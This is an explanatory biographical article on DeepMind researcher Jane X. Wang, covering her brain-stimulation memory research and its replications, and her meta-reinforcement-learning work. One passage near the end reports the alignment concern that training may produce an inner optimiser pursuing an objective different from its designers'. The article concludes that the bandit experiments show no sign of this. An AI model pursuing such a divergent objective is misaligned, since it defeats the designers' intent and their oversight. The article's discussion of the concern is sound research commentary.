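# Jane X. Wang: from physics and memory research to Google DeepMind

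## What did Wang study before working on AI?

Jane X. Wang, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, studied physics and human memory before working on AI. Wang earned a doctorate in applied physics at the University of Michigan in 2010, simulating networks of brain cells, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University in Illinois, scanning people's brains while they read, remembered and made decisions. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, which Wang wrote at DeepMind with Kurth-Nelson and other colleagues, introduced an approach they named deep meta-reinforcement learning. Wang has since worked on language models and on agents that play games.

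A few terms recur throughout Wang's career. An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units. Its weights are the strengths of those connections, and training changes them. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can carry information from one moment to the next. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

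Meta-learning means learning to learn. In *Can Meta-Learning Unlock the Magic of AI?*, an interview with the investment firm LDV Capital, Wang described it as improving the learning process itself, and gave the example of programming languages. A programmer learns a third language faster than the first because much of what was hard the first time, such as understanding loops, carries over. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a slow reinforcement learning process trains a network that then learns new tasks from reward by itself. DeepMind (2018) reported that such a network could adapt to new tasks even with its weights frozen.

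The remaining terms come from brain science. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that people need to form memories of events and associations. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, is involved in planning, decisions and flexible behaviour. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events. AI researchers also use the term for a store of past situations that an agent can look up.

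### Model brains and cells in a dish

Wang earned two degrees in applied physics at Michigan, a master's in 2008 and a doctorate in 2010, according to *Jane Wang*, a Northwestern University profile from Wang's early postdoctoral years. *Jane Xiaojing Wang, Ph.D.*, an entry in the user-edited academic family tree Neurotree, lists Michal Zochowski as the supervisor and gives the thesis title as *Theoretical and experimental studies of neuronal network dynamics: Relating topology to function*. Wang and Zochowski also published together, which is consistent with the entry. "Topology" here means the pattern of connections between cells, and Wang continued to study how a network's wiring affects what it can do for the next several years.

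For part of the doctoral work, Wang ran computer simulations of memory systems that joined a model hippocampus to a model neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly, and the memories become established in the neocortex over time, a process called consolidation. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 083 Jane Wang* (2020), Wang described building spiking networks to mimic this process. In a spiking network, each model cell stays silent until its input crosses a threshold, then sends a brief pulse to the cells it connects to. These networks are closer to biology than those in most AI systems, whose units pass on numbers.

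In *Interactions of Excitatory and Inhibitory Feedback Topologies in Facilitating Pattern Separation and Retrieval*, for example, Wang and Zochowski (2012) examine how the layout of two kinds of feedback helps a network keep similar patterns apart and still retrieve each one. They treat a memory as a group of cells more densely connected to one another than to the rest of the network. Recalling the memory means activating that group and not the others. Excitatory feedback, in which active cells stimulate one another, helps a partly active group become fully active, but too much of it can spread activity to neighbouring memories. Inhibitory feedback, in which active cells suppress others, can prevent that spread, but too much of it also suppresses the memory being recalled.

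In the other part of the doctorate, Wang studied living cultures of hippocampal cells, which grow connections in a dish, outside the brain. This work included *Functional clustering in hippocampal cultures* (2010), a paper in *Physical Biology* on how the structure of such a network relates to its activity. Functional clustering means grouping cells by how they fire together, whether or not they are next to each other.

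Wang later said on the Brain Inspired podcast that this work had involved only very specific knowledge of the hippocampus and how to model it, along with some cell culture experiments, and no broad expertise in brain regions or human thinking. Wang gained experience studying people at Northwestern.

### Reading in the scanner

Wang's first postdoctoral post was in the group of Luís Amaral, a complex systems specialist in Northwestern's department of chemical and biological engineering. She also worked with James Booth, a researcher on language and the brain, whom Neurotree lists as her postdoctoral adviser from 2010. She still used network analysis, but now to study children performing mental tasks.

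In *Changes in Task-Related Functional Connectivity across Multiple Spatial Scales* (2013), Wang, Bartolotti and colleagues analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 39 healthy children aged 9 to 15. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. In the scanner, each child saw two words, one after the other, and pressed a button to show whether the words rhymed. The children could not rely on spelling alone, because some pairs looked alike without rhyming (*pint* and *mint*) and others rhymed without looking alike (*jazz* and *has*). They got 86% right on average, with individual scores from 58% to 98%.

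The team divided the brain areas that responded to the task into 621 cubes, six millimetres on a side. For every pair of cubes, they calculated functional connectivity, which measures how closely the activity of the two rose and fell together. A clustering algorithm then sorted the cubes into a hierarchy of two large systems, nine blocks within those systems, and 33 clusters within the blocks. Wang and colleagues scanned people during a task and kept the weak and negative connections, whereas many earlier studies had scanned people at rest or kept only the connections above a cut-off. They looked for the connections associated with better reading.

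Cubes within the same cluster had the strongest connections, but the strength of these local links was almost unrelated to a child's accuracy (r = 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Children with stronger longer-range connections tended to be more accurate, whether those connections were between different blocks of the same system (r = 0.35) or between the two systems (r = 0.33). A few hub clusters, including the left hippocampus and areas that other researchers had already tied to reading, did seem to have stronger local links in the better readers, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

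These correlations are modest. At an r of 0.35, connection strength accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Because the team tested four types of link, neither long-range result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Older children also tended to score higher, and other researchers had found that long-range connections strengthen with age, so it is hard to separate reading skill from general maturity. A correlation also cannot show whether strong connections lead to good reading or whether good readers use their brains in a way that produces strong connections. To settle that, a researcher has to change the connections and see whether performance changes too.

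### Strengthening a memory network from outside

Wang's best-known work in neuroscience did this for memory instead of reading. Wang did the work in Joel Voss's laboratory at Northwestern, which she joined in 2012, according to Neurotree. Neuroscientists had long believed that the hippocampus forms associations by interacting with many regions of the cortex. Patients with hippocampal damage had shown that the hippocampus is necessary, but they could not show that this interaction is necessary too. In *Targeted enhancement of cortical-hippocampal brain networks and associative memory*, published in *Science*, Wang, Rogers and colleagues (2014) tried to increase the interaction in 16 healthy adults and then tested their memory.

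The team used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A researcher holds a coil of wire over the head, and the coil's magnetic pulses induce small electric currents in the brain tissue underneath. TMS reaches only the surface of the brain, and the hippocampus lies too deep, so the team looked for a place on the surface that was already strongly connected to the hippocampus.

The team first scanned each person at rest. In each scan, they picked a target point in the left hippocampus, then searched the left lateral parietal cortex, an area towards the back and side of the head, for the spot whose activity most closely followed the target's. The best spot differed from person to person, so they chose it individually. They also had to adjust the strength of the pulses. Wang explained on Brain Inspired that researchers base it on how strong a pulse over the motor area must be to make the thumb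 twitch, which varies between people.

Each participant then received about 20 minutes of stimulation a day for five days in a row. Each session included 1,600 pulses, in two-second bursts with 28 seconds of rest between them. In a separate week, each participant received a sham treatment, with the coil in the same place but the pulses too weak to affect brain cells. Half of the participants had the sham week first.

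In the memory test, participants looked at 20 photographs of faces, for about three seconds each, while the experimenter read out an unrelated common noun with each face. After about a minute of doing something else, they saw the faces again in a new order and had to recall the word that went with each. Every test used new faces and words, so nobody could improve by remembering the old ones. The final test took place about 24 hours after the last stimulation session, so any gain it measured had outlasted the stimulation by about a day.

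After the real treatment, participants recalled roughly 30% more pairs than at the start of the week, according to Alzforum's news report on the study, *Boosting Memory Through Stimulation of a Brain Network*. Their recall did not change significantly after the sham. Scores on tests of attention, language and other abilities did not change either. The scans showed stronger connectivity between the hippocampal target and four regions of the cortex. In parts of those regions, the participants with the largest increases in connectivity also had the largest gains in memory.

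The change in connectivity was also very local. Three millimetres from the chosen point in the hippocampus, it was only about 17% as large as at the target. When the team stimulated other volunteers in the same way over the motor cortex, which does not reliably belong to this network, neither connectivity nor memory changed. Both findings count against the idea that any strong stimulation of the scalp would have had the same effect, for instance by making people more alert.

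Northwestern University's announcement, *Electric Current to Brain Boosts Memory*, focused almost entirely on the memory gain and on possible treatments for stroke and Alzheimer's disease. It quoted Wang on the method's advantage over drugs: "No medication could be as specific as TMS for these memory networks." But Voss added that it would take years of research to determine whether the method was safe or effective for patients.

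The memory result was the weaker part of the paper. The crucial comparison, between the gain in the real week and the gain in the sham week, had a P value of 0.043. If stimulation had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about four times in a hundred. The study had 16 participants and only one memory test showed an effect, so the result justifies little more than repeating the experiment.

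### How the result has held up

Voss's laboratory repeated the procedure with 16 new participants, a different scanner, a different stimulator and a different team collecting the data (Hermiller, Karp and colleagues, 2019, *Episodic memory improvements due to noninvasive stimulation targeting the cortical–hippocampal network*). Wang had collected most of the original data. Hermiller and colleagues dropped two people whose scores had changed drastically, one up and one down. The remaining 14 improved by 28.6% after real stimulation and by 2.3% after sham, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The researchers also checked whether better learning came with faster forgetting of older material, and found no reliable sign of it.

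The raw scores show a less clear-cut effect than the percentages. Across the two experiments, 29 people averaged 8.8 words out of 20 before real stimulation and 10.7 after it. In the sham week, they averaged 10.6 both before and after, so real stimulation had apparently lifted them only to the level at which the sham week began. Hermiller and colleagues attribute the high starting score for sham to carry-over, because people who had real stimulation first were still doing better when they came back for the sham week. The data fit this explanation, since the two halves of the sample scored about the same on the first test, before any treatment, but the half that had already had real stimulation was clearly ahead at the start of the second week.

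A gain that lasts for weeks after five short sessions is surprising, though, and it has been weaker in the laboratory's other experiments. Hermiller and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found a better way to memorise the pairs and kept using it.

FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Targeted enhancement of cortical-hippocampal brain networks and associative memory*, lists this as the only direct replication on record and marks it as successful. It was not independent, since Voss and Hermiller co-wrote both papers. Other groups have tried close variants. He Wang, Jin and colleagues in Tianjin used a similar face-and-word test to compare stimulation sites, and also reported an improvement (*Cortico-Hippocampal Brain Connectivity-Guided Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, 2020).

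By 2026 there were enough experiments of this type to combine. Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*, pooled 38 studies with 1,009 participants, some of them patients with memory disorders. To put different tests on one scale they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between people:

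g = J × (average score with stimulation − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small studies to exaggerate effects. For episodic memory, the pooled g was 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with stimulation does better than about 67% of people without it. For tests of attention, language and other abilities, g was 0.04, or practically zero. Stimulation seems to act on memory in particular, as argued in the 2014 paper.

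Stimulation had larger effects when people had to recall something than when they only had to recognise it. Its effects were also much larger when it came before learning than when it came between learning and the test, where the average effect was close to zero. The 2014 experiment had both features that went with larger effects, and for studies of that kind the estimate rises to 0.66. The evidence is weaker for choosing a separate site for each person, the most laborious step in Wang's procedure. Effects tended to be larger in studies that did this, but the difference was no longer significant once the team removed outliers.

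The estimate of 0.44 may be too high. Egger's test, a standard check for missing studies, was strongly positive (p < 0.001). There were fewer small studies with negative results than expected, as would happen if such results tend to go unpublished. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues see no conclusive evidence of publication bias, partly because their main findings hold up without the outliers, but removing outliers doesn't restore studies that were never published. Voss is again a co-author, and he helped select the 38 studies and co-wrote at least seven of them. The effect could still be real, and many of the experiments came from other laboratories. Given these concerns, though, a large trial by an unconnected group would be more useful than another pooled estimate.

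In the commentary *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation*, Riddle (2026), a psychologist at Florida State University who took no part in the analysis, calls the overall effect small to moderate. Riddle points out that nearly all the evidence comes from computerised laboratory tests. Nobody yet knows whether the treatment helps people remember things in daily life.

### How people decide what to find out

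Besides their work on stimulation, Wang and Voss (2014) studied how people learning about a new situation choose where to look next, since they cannot look at everything. In June 2014, two months before the *Science* paper, they published *Brain networks for exploration decisions utilizing distinct modeled information types during contextual learning*. They built models to quantify the different types of information a learner might act on, and matched these to activity in separate brain networks. How well people learned was related to how these networks interacted during their choices.

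Designers of RL systems face a similar problem. A system that always takes the action with the best record so far may never discover a better one, so it has to spend some of its time trying other actions. A 2015 paper by Wang, Voss and N. J. Cohen was even closer to the later work at DeepMind. They considered how the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex might work together to produce adaptive behaviour, and proposed that the brain uses memory to help it simulate actions rapidly and covertly.

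Wang told Brain Inspired that this kind of cognitive science felt closer to AI than experiments on the electrical activity of cells did. Cognitive scientists want to know what people are doing when they learn, regardless of the underlying mechanism, and Wang saw AI as similarly "more about the cognitive function itself rather than the implementation".

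## How did Wang come to DeepMind, and what is meta-reinforcement learning?

Wang told LDV Capital that she felt "a little bit lost" about her career after her doctorate, then became obsessed with artificial intelligence early in her postdoc. This was around 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, won a major contest and helped start the deep learning boom. Wang was not consciously aware of that, and thought the science fiction she was reading might have influenced her. She wanted to figure out how to program the brain, and decided that she first needed a background in neuroscience and then stronger technical skills.

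She applied to DeepMind by email, with a cover letter, and heard nothing for about three months. The invitation to an interview had gone to her spam folder, and she almost missed it.

It is unclear when Wang moved to DeepMind. One career profile implies that she joined around 2016, but she recalled applying before the company's first paper came out, and its paper on Atari games was released in December 2013. She was still publishing with Voss in 2014 and 2015, although papers often appear after an author has left. By November 2016, she was listing DeepMind as her employer.

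She worried about leaving academia. On Brain Inspired, she described a culture in which people who left seemed to have given up and could never come back. At DeepMind, she found that she published more than before, didn't have to apply for grants, and could start a project with someone on another team straight away. Projects could take a few months instead of a couple of years, though she sometimes missed spending five months on one paper.

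### A network that learns with its weights frozen

By 2016, deep RL systems, which apply RL to many-layered neural networks, could beat people at Atari games and Go. But they needed enormous amounts of practice and usually mastered only one narrow kind of task. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, released that November, Wang and colleagues tried to train a network to learn new tasks quickly. They built on work from 2001 by Hochreiter and colleagues, who had trained recurrent networks on series of related problems and, at each step, gave the network the right answer to the previous step. Wang and colleagues gave their network only its last action and the reward it had received.

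Training consists of many episodes. At the start of each one, the program draws a new task at random from a family of related tasks and resets the network's activity, so the network remembers nothing specific about the last task. At every step, the network receives its last action, the reward that followed and anything it can currently observe, and then chooses its next action. Across episodes, a standard RL algorithm adjusts the weights to make the total reward as large as possible:

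J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

θ stands for the weights, r₁ for the reward at the first step, and T for the number of steps in an episode. E is the average over the tasks in the family and the random outcomes within each task. In practice, the team counted later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

The algorithm they used, advantage actor-critic, also trains the network to predict how much reward is still to come. It changes the weights to make the network more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than predicted, and less likely to repeat those that turned out worse, in similar circumstances.

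This slow adjustment of the weights is the outer loop. The inner loop is the fast learning within an episode, which nobody programs directly. Because J counts the reward from the whole episode, a network does best if it uses the early steps to identify the task and the later steps to earn reward using that information. The outer loop therefore favours weights that make the network's activity work as a learning procedure. To check this, the team froze the weights after training and gave the network new tasks. Any improvement during an episode then had to come from the network's activity.

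### Slot machines with unknown odds

The simplest tests were bandit tasks, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The network chooses between two machines 100 times. Each machine pays out with a fixed chance that the network does not know, so it has to balance trying both machines against playing the one that looks better. Wang and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward lost by playing the worse machine:

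regret = sum over all plays of (chance of winning on the better machine − chance of winning on the machine played)

In the first experiment, the team drew each machine's chance of paying out independently, anywhere between 0 and 1. They trained a network with just 48 recurrent units for 20,000 episodes, then tested it on 300 new episodes with its weights frozen. It had lower regret than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB. It did worse than Gittins indices, the team's optimal benchmark, which score each machine on both its record so far and the value of finding out more about it. The network did no better than chance when the team removed the reward from its inputs.

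These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations. The team chose the five using half of the test episodes and reported their scores on the other half. This procedure is fair, but the results show what the method can do when well tuned rather than what a typical run achieves.

A specialist could have programmed a good player for that task by hand. The second experiment is more interesting, because the two machines were linked: if the first paid with chance p, the second paid with chance 1 − p. Suppose that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as in one version of the task. Before any play, the expected chance of winning is 1/2 on both machines. A win on the first makes high values of p more likely, in proportion to p itself, and its expected chance rises to

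∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The expected chance on the second machine falls to 1/3, even though nobody has played it. If the machines were unrelated, it would have stayed at 1/2. More generally, after n plays on linked machines, the expected chance on the first is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where k is the number of wins on the first machine plus the number of losses on the second.

The link also removes the need to explore. Say a player wins once and loses once on the first machine. If the machines are unrelated, both have an expected chance of winning of 1/2, but the second is worth trying because the player knows nothing about it. If they are linked, a play on either one gives the same information about p, so the player can choose whichever looks better.

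A recurrent network can exploit this without the formula by keeping a running tally in its activity. For linked machines one tally is enough, because a win on the first machine and a loss on the second both count in favour of the first. Weights that produce this kind of tally earn more reward, so the outer loop shifts the network toward them. In *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning*, slides for a 2017 symposium, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues wrote that the network uses its weights to learn what the tasks have in common and its activity to learn the details of the current task. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper that Wang co-wrote, draws on theoretical results showing that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learners, which make the best possible use of their evidence given what they knew beforehand.

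In the 2016 experiments, networks trained on linked machines did about as well on linked machines as Gittins indices, and better than networks trained on unrelated machines. But the networks trained on linked machines did worse on unrelated ones, because they relied on a link that wasn't there. The difficulty of the training tasks also mattered. Networks trained on easy pairs, with chances of 0.1 and 0.9, did well on hard pairs, with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, but networks trained only on hard pairs did relatively poorly on the others.

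A third experiment tested whether a network would give up reward to gain information. Each episode allowed five plays on 11 machines. Nine machines paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which machine paid 5. On the first play, the informative machine was the worst choice, paying 0.55 on average compared with 1.4 for any of the others. The trained network played it anyway, then went straight to the machine that paid 5. That strategy earns about 20.6 per episode, whereas trying the ordinary machines one by one until the 5 turns up earns about 11. Thompson sampling used the second strategy, even when the team gave it the correct starting assumptions.

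In the remaining experiments, the team made the odds change during an episode and tried tasks from psychology and navigation. When the odds changed quickly, the network gave recent results more weight, as a good learner should. The navigation result came from a separate DeepMind project by Mirowski and colleagues, in which an agent took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal in a maze the first time and about 30 on later visits.

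Duan and colleagues (2016) independently described essentially the same method in *RL²* in the same month as Wang's team. Wang and colleagues noted that Duan's group concentrated on tasks with little shared structure, such as bandits with random odds, while their own group was mainly interested in structure that a network could exploit. Wang and colleagues trace the term "meta-RL" to 1996 work by Schmidhuber and others, which did not use neural networks.

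### From the network to the brain

Wang told Simpleweb, a British software company, that the meta-RL research was probably the work she was most proud of, because it tied together her interests in AI and neuroscience. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2018, emphasized the neuroscience. Wang wrote it with Kurth-Nelson, five others, and Matthew Botvinick, who was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research.

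The paper addresses a puzzle about dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to send signals. In the standard theory, bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the total future reward the animal expects, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. When δ is positive, dopamine strengthens the connections that led to the action. But researchers had found that the prefrontal cortex also keeps track of recent actions, rewards and the value of each option, as if it were running an RL algorithm of its own, which raised the question of why the brain would need two.

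Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex by slowly adjusting its connections over many tasks (the outer loop), and that prefrontal activity then does the fast learning within each task. They tested the idea in six computer simulations, using a recurrent network to represent the prefrontal cortex and the surrounding circuits, and compared the results with published data from people and animals. In the simulation with changing odds, the network's weights were trained at a learning rate of 0.00005, but the learning rates the team estimated from its behaviour were orders of magnitude higher.

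One simulation recreated a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six tries, he replaced them with two new objects. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but with practice they needed only one try to learn which object in a new pair hid food. If the first object they picked had food, they stuck with it, and if not, they switched.

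The DeepMind version used photographs on a simulated screen, and the network chose one by turning its view towards it. Its first choice in each set was a guess, but from the second choice on it was almost always right, even with photographs it had never seen and with its weights frozen. The network did just as well when the wrong photograph changed on every try, so it was not relying on seeing the same pair repeatedly.

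Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, but their learning curves look much like those of Harlow's monkeys. These networks took a median of 4,875 episodes to go from first beating chance to top performance, whereas the monkeys were close to perfect after about 300 pairs of objects. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the monkeys already had a lifetime of experience.

Another simulation used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to separate two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever was followed by reward, while a model-based learner also considers how its actions lead to outcomes. In the task, choosing left leads to place A 80% of the time and place B 20% of the time, and choosing right does the reverse. One place has a 90% chance of giving a reward and the other has a 10% chance, and these chances occasionally swap.

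Suppose a player chooses left, happens to land in B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner infers that B is probably the good place and that going right is the better way to reach it. If B is the good place, going right wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and going left only 26%.

The network switched to the right, as rats usually do in this task, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89). This could explain why other researchers had found signs of model-based knowledge in dopamine signals, which is hard to reconcile with the standard theory. In the simulation, the prefrontal network supplies the prediction V, so whatever it has learned about the task also affects the prediction error δ.

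It is less certain that the network plans ahead. In 2016, Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents the situation in the right way, and said they suspected their network did this. For the 2018 paper, they examined how results from several earlier trials affected each choice, and concluded that the pattern ruled out one such alternative. The network was also more consistent than people, who show a mixture of the two kinds of learning.

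### Testing the theory in animals

All of this evidence came from simulations. As NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* pointed out, the 2018 paper did not show that the brain works this way. It suggested disrupting the dopamine supply to the prefrontal cortex to see whether animals stop getting better at Harlow's task. Wang and colleagues had similarly predicted that interfering with dopamine signals during early training should hinder model-based behaviour.

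Wang told Brain Inspired that the match between network and brain was rough and not "an exact sort of mapping". For example, the simulations mostly treat the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, although its regions differ. She also said the theory was hard to test because neuroscientists usually train an animal until it performs well, which can take months, and only then start recording from its brain. They therefore miss the period when the outer loop would be building the inner one.

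Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, in mice that chose between two water spouts. The better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning, and over weeks of training the mice got better at following the changes. In five mice, the team used light to block an enzyme that brain cells need to strengthen their connections. They did this for three seconds after every choice, in 30 daily sessions.

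These animals learned to use their recent rewards more slowly than five control mice, although the two groups performed about equally for the first five days. But mice that were already experts could still adjust from one trial to the next when the team blocked the enzyme. Shutting down activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, however, did impair the experts. This is what the theory predicts if changing connections build the skill and activity then carries it out.

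The experiment does not settle dopamine's role, because Hattori and colleagues blocked changes in the connections, not the dopamine signal itself. The block also delayed learning but did not prevent it, so other brain areas may contribute. And the mice apparently failed to learn something that the networks learned on the same task. Once a spout was loaded with water, it stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so it was worth returning to a neglected spout now and then.

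The long recordings that Wang wanted have also begun to appear. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded 70 to 500 cells at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats, over dozens of sessions. The rats looked for rewards in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. Partway through, the team introduced a new rule. If a rat stayed in one patch, the chance of a reward at a port it had just visited fell by 80% and recovered only after the rat went to another patch.

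Early on, a reward and a missed reward pushed the rats' brain activity in nearly opposite directions. Once the rats had learned the rule, activity moved towards leaving the patch after either outcome, as if they knew that the patch was running out even when it had just given a reward. Activity across the whole group of cells developed differently over time, though individual cells did not respond more strongly on average than before. This fits the idea that slow learning reshapes the fast process, but Sun and colleagues only observed the change, so their data cannot show what caused it.

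Other studies still compare trained networks with brain recordings. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), a meta-RL network trained to choose between two pictures reproduced a pattern from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques, where activity alternates between the values of the two options. Such resemblances make the theory more plausible, but disrupting dopamine while animals learn would be a much more severe test.

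### A second learner inside the first

The result also interested alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) had warned that training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, and that its objective might differ from the one used to train it. A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, prompted a debate about whether meta-RL was an early example. One commenter objected that the finding was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that faces a new bandit problem in every episode cannot know which machine is best, so a good policy has to depend on what the agent has seen so far, which is a form of learning. Training on many related tasks did make this outcome likely, though a second learner could cause problems even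 if it was expected. But the bandit experiments provide no evidence of the danger Hubinger and colleagues described, because the inner loop learned to collect the same reward that the outer loop used to train it.

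## How did Wang and colleagues extend meta-reinforcement learning?

The first meta-RL networks could learn a new task quickly, but they forgot it as soon as the next one began. Between 2018 and 2021, Wang and other DeepMind researchers tried to fix this forgetting and tested meta-RL on harder problems. Sam Ritter led the work on memory and Ishita Dasgupta led the work on cause and effect. Wang was second author of both papers. She also led a project on cooperation and built Alchemy, a game for testing meta-learning, with Michael King as equal first author.

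### Remembering a solved task

When a task ends, the program resets the network's activity, which erases what the network learned by exploring. If the same slot machines come back later, the network has to explore them again, because its weights hold only what the tasks have in common.

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave the network a place to save its activity. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network that carries information forward in a list of numbers, its cell state. At the end of each task, the program stores the cell state with a cue that identifies the task. When a cue appears later, the program finds the most similar stored cue and retrieves the state saved with it. The network then mixes the old state into its current one:

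c(now) = i × c(input) + f × c(previous) + r × c(stored)

Here i, f and r are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each ingredient gets through. An ordinary LSTM has only the first two terms. The network learns to set the new gate, r, as it does the others. Because the stored state has the same format as the current one, the rest of the network can already use it. When the team supplied the stored state as an extra input instead, performance fell to chance, almost certainly because the 50 additional numbers made it hard for the network to pick out the last action and reward.

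In one test, the agent had ten plays on ten slot machines, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. A barcode showed which set of machines it faced, and each barcode appeared several times. An agent that remembers the good machine can expect nine wins in ten plays, compared with 1.8 for playing at random. The team regularly reshuffled the pairing of barcodes and machines so that the network could not store the answers in its weights. The agent with the memory earned far more than one without it, and more than one that simply received the barcode as an input.

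Ritter and colleagues then replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, drawn differently each time. With its weights frozen, the agent matched standard bandit methods the first time it saw a character and beat them after seeing it a few more times. The comparison was unfair because the standard methods had no memory of earlier episodes. The agent also handled familiar machines in new pairs, and in a small grid maze it went straight to the hidden goal on its second visit. In a version of the two-step task with reminders of past episodes, it used the same mix of strategies that other researchers had found in people.

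These tasks made remembering fairly easy because each one came with a clear label and the program could time its saves to the end of each task. It is also uncertain how well the new gate filters memories. In the two-step task, the gate's average value was 0.365 when the agent used a reminder and chose correctly, and 0.358 when it chose wrongly.

### Learning about cause and effect

People who exercise more may have healthier hearts partly because they are younger. To predict what exercise itself would do, a reasoner has to separate its effect from that of age. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks something that an outsider has brought about:

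p(health | exercise) = Σ p(health | exercise, age) × p(age | exercise)

p(health | do(exercise)) = Σ p(health | exercise, age) × p(age)

Both sums run over all ages. The first describes people who happen to exercise, who may be younger than average. The second describes what would happen if people of all ages had to exercise.

Dasgupta, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a network could learn this distinction from reward alone. In each episode, the program created a new system of five variables, one of them hidden. A variable could raise another, lower it or have no effect on it, and each had a little random noise. The agent had four steps to gather information. Then the program forced one visible variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as a reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on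 average, and merely avoiding the forced variable earns 0.

Suppose A pushes B in the opposite direction, so B is usually close to −A. Seeing B at −5 would suggest that A is near 5. But if the program has forced B to −5, A is unaffected and stays near 0. A player who relied on correlation would pick A and earn almost nothing.

In the observational setting, the agent could observe the variables but not change them. The most successful version could choose a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5. This agent earned more than the best possible player that knew every correlation but nothing about causes. Its advantage came entirely from quizzes in which another variable influenced the forced one, because correlation gives the wrong answer in those cases.

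In the interventional setting, the agent could set a variable to 5 and see what changed. This is useful when a hidden variable affects two visible ones, since observation alone often cannot reveal whether one of them causes the other. Overall, the agent did only slightly better than one that could only observe (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better when there was such a hidden variable.

In the counterfactual setting, the agent had to work out which variable would have been highest on the previous step if the program had forced a different variable. The noise was the same in both cases, so the agent could infer it from the actual step and apply it to the imagined one. It earned more reward than the interventional agent, but only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest.

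In all three settings, agents that chose which variables to examine did better than agents that examined them at random. The team froze the weights and tested the agents on 408 systems they had never encountered, so the agents had not just memorised the answers. But the systems were small and came from the same family as the training systems, and training had repeatedly rewarded causal answers. Dasgupta and colleagues left larger and more realistic problems to later work.

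### Evolving a motive to cooperate

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) put agents in groups and let evolution shape part of their reward, whereas agents in the earlier work had learned alone from rewards that the designers had fixed. The team presented the paper at a conference in Montreal in 2019.

They used two games in which five players collect apples on a grid. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and stop growing once a patch is bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples run out. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the players keep a shared water source clean. Cleaning earns nothing, and while one player cleans, the others can take the apples. In both games, a player can also fine another, which lowers the fining player's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

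Each player learned from its own reward plus a second term, u, that depended on how everyone was doing:

total reward = own reward + u(f), where u(f) = v · max(0, Wf + b)

The list f holds the recent rewards of all five players, with older rewards fading by half about every 27 steps. W, b and v are the weights of the reward network, which has only two hidden units. These weights determined whether another player's success added to an agent's reward or subtracted from it. RL trained the players' behaviour using the resulting rewards. Over a much longer period, the program copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to them.

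Giving each player its own reward network helped little. The program scored each network by how many apples its player collected, and a player motivated to clean the water spends time on that while the others eat. Evolution therefore favoured selfish networks. When matched at random, these players did no better in Cleanup than players without a reward network, and only moderately better in Harvest.

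Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and judged it by the group's total score. They still judged each player's behaviour by that player's own results. With a shared network, a generous motive could not lose out to a selfish one within the same game, and groups with a useful motive collected more apples. Without reward networks, groups scored a total of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Groups with a shared network did much better in both games. They did as well as groups given a dislike of inequality, a motive that Hughes and others had designed by hand for an earlier paper, and as well as groups in a system that let cooperative players play only with one another.

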